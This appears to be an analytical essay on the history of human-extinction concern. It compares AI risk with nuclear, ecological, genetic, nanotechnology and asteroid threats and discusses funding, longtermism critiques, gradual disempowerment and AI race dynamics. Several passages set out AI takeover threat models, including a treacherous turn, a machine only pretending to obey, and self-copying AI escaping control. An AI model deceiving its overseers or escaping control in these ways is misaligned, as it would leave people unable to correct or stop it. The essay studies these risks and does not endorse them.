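On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Any such framework would need the support of the United States and China, which are rivals. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between them could bring war, leave either country behind, or end with both losing control of AI. Trump has expressed the opposing view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

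### Who set the agenda?

Some critics explain the rise of concern about AI by who benefits from it. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to win rules that would hold back their competitors. Others, including Torres, argue that talk of a future superintelligence distracts people from harm that AI companies are already doing. *Extinction of the human species* records the broader complaint that concern for humanity as a whole can draw attention away from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples already face.

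The donors have close ties to the industry. Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Open Philanthropy's director. He was engaged to the sister of one of them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also open about shaping the field. Its staff consider it part of their jobs to "help create" organisations they think are missing. There is far more money for work on AI than on nuclear winter, which researchers will notice when they choose a subject.

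Dependence on a few donors can also discourage criticism. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said that while they were writing *Democratising Risk*, people disagreed over whether it should be published at all and whether it would cost them and their institutions funding.

The charge against the companies is weaker, because many of them have played down the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. The Bulletin's board noted in 2026 that industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or weaken its AI law. Some companies may gain from strict rules, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to tell governments its product might kill everyone.

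Concern about AI came before the donors' money. Turing and Good wrote about machines escaping human control decades before these donors made their fortunes, and AI was already tied for first in the 2008 survey, when the Oxford institute was small and Open Philanthropy didn't exist. The funding does much more to explain why so many people now work on AI risk than why researchers began to worry about it.

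Some of the most prominent warnings also came from scientists who had little to gain from them. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Bengio was a university professor in Montreal. Both had made their names in deep learning, so they were warning about their own life's work. In 2025 Bengio founded a research organisation with money from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which ties him to the same donors, but by then he had been giving the same warning for two years.

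The 2023 survey of AI researchers covered many more people, asking 2,778 who had published AI papers about the long-term effects of advanced AI. *Extinction of the human species* reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad, although many leading researchers consider such an outcome highly unlikely. Most of the researchers invited didn't reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to take part. Even so, a few donors could hardly have produced the answers of a thousand or more scientists, most of whom they had never funded.

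## The return of ecological thinking, and sudden versus gradual AI risk

While effective altruists were moving money towards AI, Earth system scientists were tracking the damage from farming, industry and fossil fuels. In the 2020s some of them began to write about human extinction. They wanted to know how dangers combine and why the same shock ruins one society but not another, because they doubted that anyone could understand extinction by asking which single danger might kill everyone. AI researchers now disagree along similar lines. Some fear a sudden takeover most, while others expect people to lose control gradually, through decisions that each seem sensible.

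### Nine planetary boundaries

In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and many colleagues proposed a set of planetary boundaries. They chose nine processes that keep the Earth system stable, including the climate, the flow of fresh water and the variety of living things. They compared present conditions with the Holocene, the mild and steady period since the last ice age, because every known civilisation arose in it. Unlike *The Limits to Growth*, the framework doesn't model the economy or forecast a collapse.

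To set a boundary, researchers choose a measurable quantity, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and estimate the level at which severe or irreversible change becomes likely. The evidence usually gives a range, so they put the boundary at the safe end and treat the other end as the start of high risk. For carbon dioxide, the range runs from 350 to 450 parts per million. The level had reached 423, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*. Crossing a boundary therefore means that the risk is rising, even if nothing has collapsed.

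The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now publishes a yearly assessment. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) puts seven of the nine processes outside their boundaries. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports how far outside they are:

| Zone | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, loss of living diversity, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, synthetic substances such as plastics |
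| Increasing risk | Land use, fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Safe | Ozone layer, fine particles in the air |

Climate change is in the top row even though carbon dioxide is below 450 parts per million, because a second measure, the extra energy that human activity traps, is well past its own high-risk level.

Researchers counted three crossed boundaries in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW. The rising count exaggerates how quickly conditions have worsened. Nobody could quantify chemical pollution in 2009, and when researchers did so years later, it was already past the limit. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson et al., 2023) likewise introduced a new measure for the living world, the share of plant growth that people take, and found it too high. But much of the change is real. The oceans became too acidic in 2025, crossing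 a seventh boundary, and the pressure is still growing on all seven, according to Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026).

### What happens to people beyond a boundary?

The count doesn't show how many people would die if the Earth system changed abruptly. *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) tried to join two separate bodies of research, one on threats to the environment and the other on threats to civilisation. Its framework has a threshold for nature and another for humanity. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Integrating the Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk Paradigms* (2020) explains that the important question is whether crossing nature's threshold would push humanity across its own.

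They illustrated the framework with phosphorus, which farmers spread on fields as fertiliser. Rain washes some of it into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae, and the algae use up the water's oxygen when they rot. Fish could die over large areas while harvests on land stayed good. If farmers ran short of phosphorus, people could go hungry without any further harm to the sea. How much people suffer depends on what they eat, what they store and how they respond.

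The attempt to join the two fields had little effect. More than ten years later, *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025) found that the two literatures still rarely engage with each other.

### "Climate Endgame"

Rockström also co-wrote "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as part of a group of eleven led by Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. "Climate Endgame" argued that scientists had neglected the worst that climate change could do, and called for a special report on it from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It proposed research on four subjects: extreme states of the Earth system that might last for centuries, how warming could kill very large numbers of people, how fragile societies are, and how climate change would combine with other dangers such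 as war.

As evidence of the neglect, Kemp later reported that more than 60% of IPCC authors in one survey expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, but fewer than 10% of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports were that high. Kemp also put the chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would cause at least 4.5°C of warming at 18%. The IPCC considers 2.5 to 4°C likely, which leaves at most a one-in-three chance of warming outside that range. Kemp's 18% is therefore near the top of what the IPCC's estimate allows.

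Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate research already gave too much attention to an extreme scenario. Thousands of studies had used a scenario in which people burn far more coal than now seems plausible. Kemp's group answered that researchers had often run this scenario but had seldom studied whether its effects could lead to famine, war or the fall of governments. Both points can be true. Kemp accepts that cheap renewable energy has made the highest emissions less likely, but warming also depends on how strongly the Earth system reacts to a given amount of greenhouse gas.

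They disagree more deeply with longtermists about what counts as a cause. William MacAskill wrote of extreme warming that "it's hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilizational collapse". Kemp might accept that sentence because of the word "directly". He points to the Maya city of Caracol, which went through two similar droughts. It survived one with few signs of trouble. The other came when the city was already suffering from war and inequality, and a long crisis followed. Someone who studied only the droughts could not have predicted the difference. A single city is weak evidence, though, and a crisis in one city is far less severe than human extinction.

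Kemp's best example of a combined danger involves geoengineering. Aircraft could counter warming by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, as a volcano does. The particles soon fall out, so the aircraft would have to keep flying. If a nuclear war or a pandemic grounded them, decades of hidden warming would arrive within a few years, on top of the first disaster. Anyone who ranked geoengineering, war and pandemics separately would miss this combined danger.

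### The techno-utopian charge

Kemp had already criticized the field's way of ranking dangers in *Democratising Risk*, which he wrote with Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They say the "Techno-Utopian Approach" of the field's founders combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and the utilitarian aim of maximizing total happiness.

Few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp object to letting a small group's values decide which dangers everyone else should worry about, especially when rich donors share those values. They don't claim that an unpopular view must be false.

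Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord's attempt to avoid this problem is circular. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then spend a long time deciding what its potential is. But an existential risk is by definition a threat to that potential, so people would have to know what it is before they could tell whether they were safe. Ord can reply that nearly every plan for the future fails if everyone is dead. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction, but the rest of the definition remains circular. For example, Ord would count a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, while someone who values equality above technology might not.

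They therefore suggest separating four questions that the field's definitions run together:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | How bad would it be if humanity died out? |
| Existential ethics | Which kinds of society are good or bad? |
| Catastrophic risk | What makes a global catastrophe more likely? |
| Extinction risk | What makes human extinction more likely? |

Scientists could then work on the last two without first agreeing on the others. This is good advice, and following it would stop newspapers from reporting Ord's 1 in 6 estimate as the chance of extinction, as they often do. The estimate also covers disasters that leave survivors.

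Cremer and Kemp also share the third-wave view that judging a risk means asking how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as studying the hazard. They warn that researchers who search for a single danger able to wipe out humanity "will end up writing science fiction". They think AI ranks high partly because there is too little evidence to rule out the stories about it, while climate change ranks low because scientists know enough to reject many of them. This is a fair warning about Ord's numbers, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is small.

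Measures taken against a danger can themselves be dangerous. The threat of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to greatly expand official secrecy and to give the president alone the power to start a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction would be used to justify even worse measures. They cite Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone from building a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Schell had given the same warning about governments that claim to protect the human race.

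As a safeguard, they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss any drastic policy before governments adopt it. They also claim that diverse groups reason better than experts, relying partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the result doesn't support such conclusions, but their case for assemblies as a check on power doesn't need that claim. Still, an assembly wouldn't necessarily choose better priorities. In the 2023 American poll, only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction.

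### How longtermists answer

Longtermists have several replies. Bostrom argued that the surveillance system would be needed if a certain kind of technology turned up, but he did not claim that such technology would turn up. Ord's book gives reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on adding up happiness, such as what people owe to earlier generations. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued in 2023 that, under the cost-benefit rules governments already use for road safety and pollution, they should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if they count only their own living citizens.

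Cremer and Kemp anticipate part of this. They say such reasons explain why extinction matters on many moral views, but not why anyone should put the far future above everything else. They are right, though studying extinction doesn't require putting the far future first.

Ord also accounts for indirect causes. He calls war between great powers an existential "risk factor", because it could make other catastrophes more likely without itself ending humanity. This answers the complaint that his list ignores how dangers interact. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to separate direct risks from indirect ones, and that Ord gives priority to the direct ones anyway.

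Their sharpest complaint about AI was that people who thought it might destroy humanity wanted to build it safely instead of stopping it. They blamed a belief that nobody can stop technology. As a counterexample they gave the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon in Vietnam. Changing the weather had little military value, so governments gave up very little. AI is much more profitable and would be harder to give up, but many people in the field now want to try. The Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky has called for an international ban.

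### AI as slow damage

The argument about hazards and fragile societies also applies to AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI doesn't have to be superhuman to make extinction more likely. For instance, two governments that believe they are in an AI race may trust each other less, cooperate less on pandemics and come closer to nuclear war. Researchers call this a structural risk because it can arise without any AI system malfunctioning or being misused.

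The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh turned the contrast into two hypotheses in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk", which appeared in 2024. A *decisive* risk is the kind that Bostrom described, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals gains an overwhelming advantage and takes over. An *accumulative* risk develops through smaller harms:

1. AI causes many separate problems, such as convincing lies, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs.
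2. The problems make one another worse. People who no longer trust the news, for example, can't agree on what to do about unemployment.
3. Governments and other institutions become less able to cope with emergencies.
4. An emergency that they would once have survived, such as an attack on several countries' power grids, sets off a collapse that nobody can reverse.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the world faces five serious shocks in a decade, each with a 1% chance of causing a collapse. The chance of at least one collapse is about 5%. If AI weakens institutions so that each shock has a 5% chance of causing a collapse, the total rises to about 23%. AI would then be responsible for most of the danger, even if all five shocks were wars, epidemics and failed harvests.

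The argument's weak point is its last step, the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Societies often recover from collapse. Germany and Japan, for example, were rich again within a few decades of 1945. A worldwide collapse might be different because no outside country would be left to help, but anyone making the argument still has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, has a better explanation of why the damage might be permanent. They argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they need them:

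1. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people bargaining power, even where they can't vote.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more and more of this work. Competition punishes any company or country that keeps using people.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose their bargaining power. A strike achieves nothing if the employer can manage without the strikers.
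4. The losses spread. Companies that run on AI use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and governments that depend on those companies have less reason to restrain them.
5. Eventually people can't take back control, and they may even lose access to the land, energy and food they need.

Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent for the third step. Governments funded by oil don't need much tax from their citizens and are often less accountable to them. Norway is rich in oil and thoroughly democratic, so the effect isn't inevitable, but its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

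Every AI in this scenario could do exactly what its owner wants. As with Carson's pesticides, no single decision would cause the harm. The harm would be permanent because people would have lost the power they needed to reverse it.

One objection is that people would have AI on their side too. If their assistants are loyal and intelligent, they could warn their owners where events are heading while voters still have time to act. Kulveit and his co-authors can answer that knowing isn't enough. A manager may understand the danger and still replace the staff with AI, because a competitor will do it otherwise. The objection works better against the claim that *everyone* would lose power. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners stay in charge. Permanent rule by a small group would be terrible, and might well count as an existential catastrophe, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

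### Why a sudden takeover may still be worse

A slow loss of control would leave years in which people could vote, strike, pass laws and learn from mistakes. A sudden takeover might leave no time for any of that, especially if it followed a treacherous turn like the one Bostrom described. Someone could therefore think that gradual disempowerment is more likely and still work on preventing sudden takeover.

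The sudden version could also come first, because replacing most workers, officials and soldiers would probably take many years. Companies and armies change slowly even when better tools exist. Rendall and colleagues point out that if AI systems can copy themselves and improve themselves quickly, they could soon be more powerful and more numerous than people. If this happens before institutions have changed, the slow process may never get very far. If progress levels off, or if engineers find reliable ways to give machines the right goals, the slow process becomes the larger worry.

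The two dangers also reinforce each other. It would be much easier for an AI to take over a country if people had already put AI in charge of the power stations, laboratories and weapons. But the dangers need different remedies. Research on making AI obedient wouldn't protect workers who had lost their bargaining power. Laws could protect those workers, but they wouldn't stop a machine that was only pretending to obey.

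### More like nuclear winter?

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack drew on the Cold War to argue for the gradual view. They objected to recent comparisons of AI with a nuclear attack, including the 2023 statement on extinction, because they thought these relied on a picture of nuclear danger from the early Cold War, before anyone knew about nuclear winter. AI was already spreading disinformation, deepening political divisions and weakening people's shared sense of reality. They expected its worst effects to come indirectly through such disruptions, like the effects of a nuclear winter.

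Sagan thought nuclear winter would make a massive attack suicidal. Similarly, a country that won a race to superintelligence and then lost control of it would have gained nothing. AI differs from nuclear winter in that people adopt it because it is useful, while nobody profits from soot or has a reason to produce a little more of it each year. This makes the gradual danger from AI harder to stop than nuclear winter and easier to overlook.

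Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack also warned that the comparison with an attack would bring back the "all-or-nothing thinking" of the arms race. Later events seem to support their warning. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the first nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a "winner-takes-all great power competition" that was undermining cooperation on all the dangers the Bulletin tracks.

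In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied nuclear deterrence to AI, proposing "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* compares to mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and then perhaps by bombing data centres. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement comparing AI with nuclear war.

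The strategy has a serious flaw. The superpowers could count each other's missiles from satellites and would have seen an attack coming. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count, and that people's estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. A government might bomb a rival's data centre over a breakthrough that had not happened, or fail to notice one that had.

But fear of extinction isn't what drives the race. Governments race because they want the advantage of winning and dread the consequences of losing. An example with invented numbers shows how differently these two fears work. Suppose a country can develop AI carefully or race, while its rival's behaviour stays the same:

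| | Careful | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity loses control of AI | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of finishing first, if humanity keeps control | 50% | 70% |

Suppose finishing first is worth +100 and finishing second −100. If humanity keeps control, being careful is worth 0 on average and racing is worth 40. Racing carries a 15% chance of losing control, which reduces its advantage to 34, and that chance is ten percentage points higher than if the country is careful. The country should therefore race only if losing control is less than 3.4 times as bad as finishing second. A government will race if it considers defeat by its rival as bad as extinction, but not if it considers extinction much worse. If the rival starts racing too, both countries return to even odds of finishing first, but the added risk remains.

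This resembles the dispute between Russell and Hook, in which the answer depended on how much worse extinction was than Communist rule. It also shows that all-or-nothing thinking, which encourages a race when applied to who wins, can be a reason to stop when applied to extinction. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's warning leaves this out. Rendall and colleagues use the danger of losing control to argue that the United States should improve safety, cooperate and avoid provoking China, which in their view doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

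### Up and Down

In his 2025 essay "A New Political Compass", Zimmer traced ecologists and transhumanists to different branches of cybernetics and argued that their quarrel was becoming as important in politics as the one between left and right. He used "Up" for people who see life mainly as information that technology can expand and eventually carry into space, and "Down" for people who see it as a web of living systems that humanity must keep in balance. He took the terms from the transhumanist FM-2030, whose manifesto "Up-Wingers" appeared in 1973.

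In Zimmer's account, neither side puts human beings first. People at the far end of Up would accept any harm to people to reach a technological future quickly. He places effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, at this extreme. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members want people to stop having children so that other species can thrive, is at the far end of Down. He fears that extremists on both sides could come to justify mass killing, because both can see human extinction as good for life. He hopes for a middle position, in which better computing could help people understand the planet's systems, and people could use that understanding to restrain technology.

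The scheme explains why Elon Musk and the nationalist Steve Bannon could support the same president while despising each other's ideas. It also fits "Climate Endgame" and "Astronomical Waste", since Rockström wants to keep the Earth within limits and Bostrom calculated what humanity would lose by staying on Earth. The prediction about mass killing has much less support. Zimmer doesn't estimate how many people hold the extreme views, and a movement that only asks its members not to have children is a poor example of a violent threat.

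Someone's position on the compass is also a poor guide to whether they want to build superintelligence. Zimmer classes the Future of Life Institute as mainstream transhumanism, squarely in the Up half. Yet in October 2025 the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

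## Does the pattern explain the focus on AI?

The hydrogen bomb was the leading extinction threat of the 1950s, and AI leads among specialists today. There are at least four explanations of how a threat comes to lead, and each makes a prediction:

- If the newest powerful technology leads, concern should rise soon after a breakthrough and fade as people get used to the technology.
- If people favour threats that fit the all-or-nothing framing of the Cold War, sudden and total dangers should rank above gradual or partial ones.
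- If money and institutions decide, funding should grow before concern does, and well-funded threats should stay near the top.
- If people follow the evidence, concern should rise and fall with what researchers find.

Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and asteroids are better tests of these explanations than the bomb and AI, which both fit most of them. All three alarmed serious scientists, but none became the lasting leading concern.

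### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that biologists have joined together. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned an experiment with DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells. As Pollack and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022), he feared that the DNA would get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and give people cancer. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he put the work on hold.

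In 1973 other Californian researchers moved a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it kept working. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and linking DNA from tumour viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

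Some scientists feared much worse than a few cancers. The virologist and Nobel laureate Macfarlane Burnet had warned in 1971 that genetic experiments on microbes might cause "accidental genocide", according to Brandt's *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025). But the roughly 150 scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 discussed the narrower problem of how to keep altered bacteria inside the laboratory. Most of them wanted to resume work under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use a weakened strain of which only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous work required airlocks and showers.

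Biologists' concern had peaked in 1974, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, but public concern was still growing. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the issue in 1976, and the next year protesters chanting "We shall not be cloned" took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum.

Experience then reassured the scientists. They came to agree that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe, and in January 1978 virologists from seven countries concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. Competition also played a part. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that a European representative told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that Europeans were already doing experiments that American rules still delayed. NIH relaxed the rules a year later. A European experiment designed to measure the danger found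 that none of the recombinant molecules it tested was as infective as the natural virus's DNA, but the committee behind it discussed the results only in February 1980, after NIH had relaxed its rules.

The broader fear came back as the technology improved. Ord ranks engineered pandemics second only to AI. In a Michigan Public (2025) report on Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says the tools are now cheap and widespread, and the stakes are "a lot higher today".

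### Nanotechnology and the missing machine

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", machines smaller than a cell that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one assembler would become 68 billion in ten hours. They would outweigh the earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw material long before then. Drexler worried that tough replicators could use living things as raw material and destroy the biosphere within days, an outcome people called "grey goo".

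The fear reached a wide public through Joy's essay in *Wired* and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002). Its best-known critic, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction, that there was no room for them, and that atoms would stick to them. In a published exchange in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the enzymes in living cells build complicated molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and can't make most of the materials Drexler had in mind. He also accused Drexler of frightening children. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

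In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, since fixed machinery in a factory would work better. That made an accident unlikely, though someone might still build self-copying machines as a weapon. The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could make such machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about the much more ordinary danger that people might inhale ultrafine particles.

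Existential-risk researchers stayed worried about nanotechnology for longer. Bostrom ranked its misuse first in 2002, and in the 2008 survey it tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. In 2020 Ord didn't give it a separate estimate, and nobody had yet built an assembler or anything close to one.

### Counting the asteroids

Concern about asteroids grew after the discovery of the iridium layer and the Chicxulub crater. In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as Earth. Four years later, NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across, and it reached that goal by about 2011.

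The search lowered the estimated risk without moving a single asteroid. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will hit the earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found about 95% of these, and none was on course to hit the earth in the next hundred years. The remaining danger came from the 5% they hadn't found:

1/6,000 × 5% = 1/120,000

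Ord estimates the chance of an impact by an asteroid more than ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, at below 1 in 150 million. NASA's spending on planetary defence nevertheless rose from about $4 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019. Some of it paid for a spacecraft that deliberately hit a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. Most of the remaining work is on asteroids that could destroy a city or a region.

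### How the four explanations do

| | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology | Asteroids | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raised concern | Gene transfer into gut bacteria | Drexler's book | Iridium layer, crater, comet impact on Jupiter | Good's argument, then rapid progress |
| What lowered it | Experience, tests, competition | No working assembler | A search of the sky | Nothing so far |
| Newest powerful technology? | Yes | Only on paper | No | Yes |
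| All-or-nothing danger? | Only to some critics | Yes | Yes, for the largest | Yes, in Bostrom's version |
| Money behind the warning? | Very little | Very little | Yes, from NASA | Little before 2015, then a great deal |
| Evidence that it could cause extinction | None | Calculations | Strong, but the chance is tiny | Disputed |

Novelty seems to help a threat get attention, but it isn't enough. Recombinant DNA was the newest powerful technology of 1974, but it never replaced the bomb as the main concern. AI tied for first place in the 2008 survey, so specialists already feared it when it could still do very little.

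The all-or-nothing framing is worse at explaining why some threats rank above others. Grey goo fits it better than any other threat, because the replicators either stay contained or consume everything, yet grey goo dropped out of the debate. The framing may better explain which version of a danger people imagine. Bostrom distinguishes "state risks" such as nuclear war, which last as long as the dangerous situation does, from "transition risks", which end once people get through a change safely. Many researchers treat superintelligence as a transition risk, as if humanity had to make it safe only once. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung's objection that making AI safe may be a long and messy job, more like curing all disease than curing polio.

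Funding is a poor explanation for why threats gain prominence. NASA spent far more on asteroids while the estimated danger from them was falling. The US government spent billions on nanotechnology in the 2000s, but nearly all of it went to developing the technology, which gave researchers a reason to dismiss grey goo. The large donations to work on AI risk came after specialists had ranked AI as the top danger, though the donations have helped to keep it there.

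Evidence explains why threats fall in priority better than why they rise. The evidence that a threat can cause a mass extinction is strongest for asteroids, but they rank low because astronomers have shown that a large impact is extremely unlikely in the near future. Nobody has been able to show that a catastrophe from AI is similarly unlikely.

Nanotechnology and AI make the most useful comparison because the two fears ranked equally in 2008. Both came from the same transhumanist circles and fitted the all-or-nothing framing, and neither had much funding. Since then AI has advanced enormously, while assemblers haven't appeared. That difference is the most likely reason the fear of AI grew and the fear of nanotechnology faded, and it counts against the view that culture or donors alone put AI first. AI's progress shows that people were right to expect powerful AI, but not that such AI would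 escape control.

The cases are few and were chosen with the outcomes already known, and new technologies are usually also the ones people understand least. Comparing the cases can rule out some simple explanations but can't show exactly how much each factor matters.

### Does one history connect the bomb, ecology and AI?

Zimmer thinks these threats belong to a single history, and makes the strongest case for this in a 2025 article about the French philosopher Michel Foucault. The article starts with a lecture Foucault gave in March 1976. He was explaining how modern states manage the health and growth of their populations when he turned to the atomic bomb. He said the bomb gave governments the power "to kill life itself", including the life they claimed to protect. He added that biologists might build viruses that nobody could control. Two years earlier, while American biologists were discussing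 their pause, he had told an audience in Rio de Janeiro that genetic research might produce an "absolute biological weapon".

Zimmer argues that the hydrogen bomb and genetic engineering changed what politics is about. A state could always ruin itself, but other people would survive and could learn from its mistakes. Since the 1950s, the survival of the species, which everyone could once take for granted, has depended on political decisions. Foucault also noticed a new kind of expert. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer specialised in one subject, but because that subject threatened everyone, he could speak about the fate of humanity. Zimmer extends this description to synthetic biologists, people who want to cool the climate artificially, and AI researchers.

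Other evidence supports the connection. Time's *Doomsday*, an article about recombinant DNA, compared the biologists' pause with 1939, when physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. AI researchers later copied the biologists when the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that people now ask whether each powerful new technology is "another Asilomar moment".

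Zimmer is right that these technologies raise the same political problem, but that doesn't mean fear of one led to fear of the next. If several inventions really could kill everyone, people would worry about each in similar ways, even if they had never read one another. Foucault didn't discuss superintelligence, and there is no sign that Bostrom or Yudkowsky took their concerns from him.

Zimmer's account of cybernetics offers a more direct link. Its founder, Norbert Wiener, wanted to classify anything that could hold off disorder for a while as living, which put animals and machines in one category. Lovelock called Gaia a more convenient term than "Biological Cybernetic System with Homeostatic Tendencies". Zimmer also quotes Drexler, from another branch of the same tradition, who complained that people accepted limits to growth "without first examining the limits of technology".

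Drexler supports Zimmer's argument more strongly than this one quotation suggests. He had worked on plans for space settlement in the 1970s, partly in response to *The Limits to Growth*, and he used that title for a chapter of *Engines of Creation*. His fear of replicators was also ecological, since he imagined artificial organisms that would outcompete natural ones. Bostrom cited Drexler in the field's founding paper in 2002, which links that paper indirectly to the ecological debates of the 1970s.

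But that path leads mainly to fears about nanotechnology, which faded. Drexler also wrote about AI, but the argument for an intelligence explosion came from Good, twenty years earlier, and reached Bostrom's circle through Vinge, Moravec and Yudkowsky, who drew mostly on computing and science fiction. Zimmer's two peer-reviewed articles deal mainly with the bomb, ecology and genetics, and he makes most of his case about AI in magazine essays.

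Zimmer's history therefore explains a good deal about the field's vocabulary and its founders' hopes, but much less about its priorities. It doesn't explain why the field puts AI ahead of nanotechnology. A good way to test the missing step would be to search the Extropians' old mailing list for arguments about ecology and nuclear war.

### If they were wrong about fallout

Torres guesses that warnings about AI are exaggerated, as Russell's were about fallout. One reason Torres gives is that it is hard to kill everyone, since people live in places as remote as Antarctica, Siberia and the Amazon rainforest. But Torres concedes that the next prophecy could still come true, however many have failed.

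Supporters of the AI warnings have several possible replies. One is that warnings can prevent what they predict. Phasing out CFCs prevented the worst damage to the ozone layer, so the chemists' warning should not count as a false alarm. But this reply doesn't excuse Russell's mistake, which was about how deadly fallout would be if a nuclear war happened. Protest may have helped to prevent such a war, but it could not change the effects of fallout.

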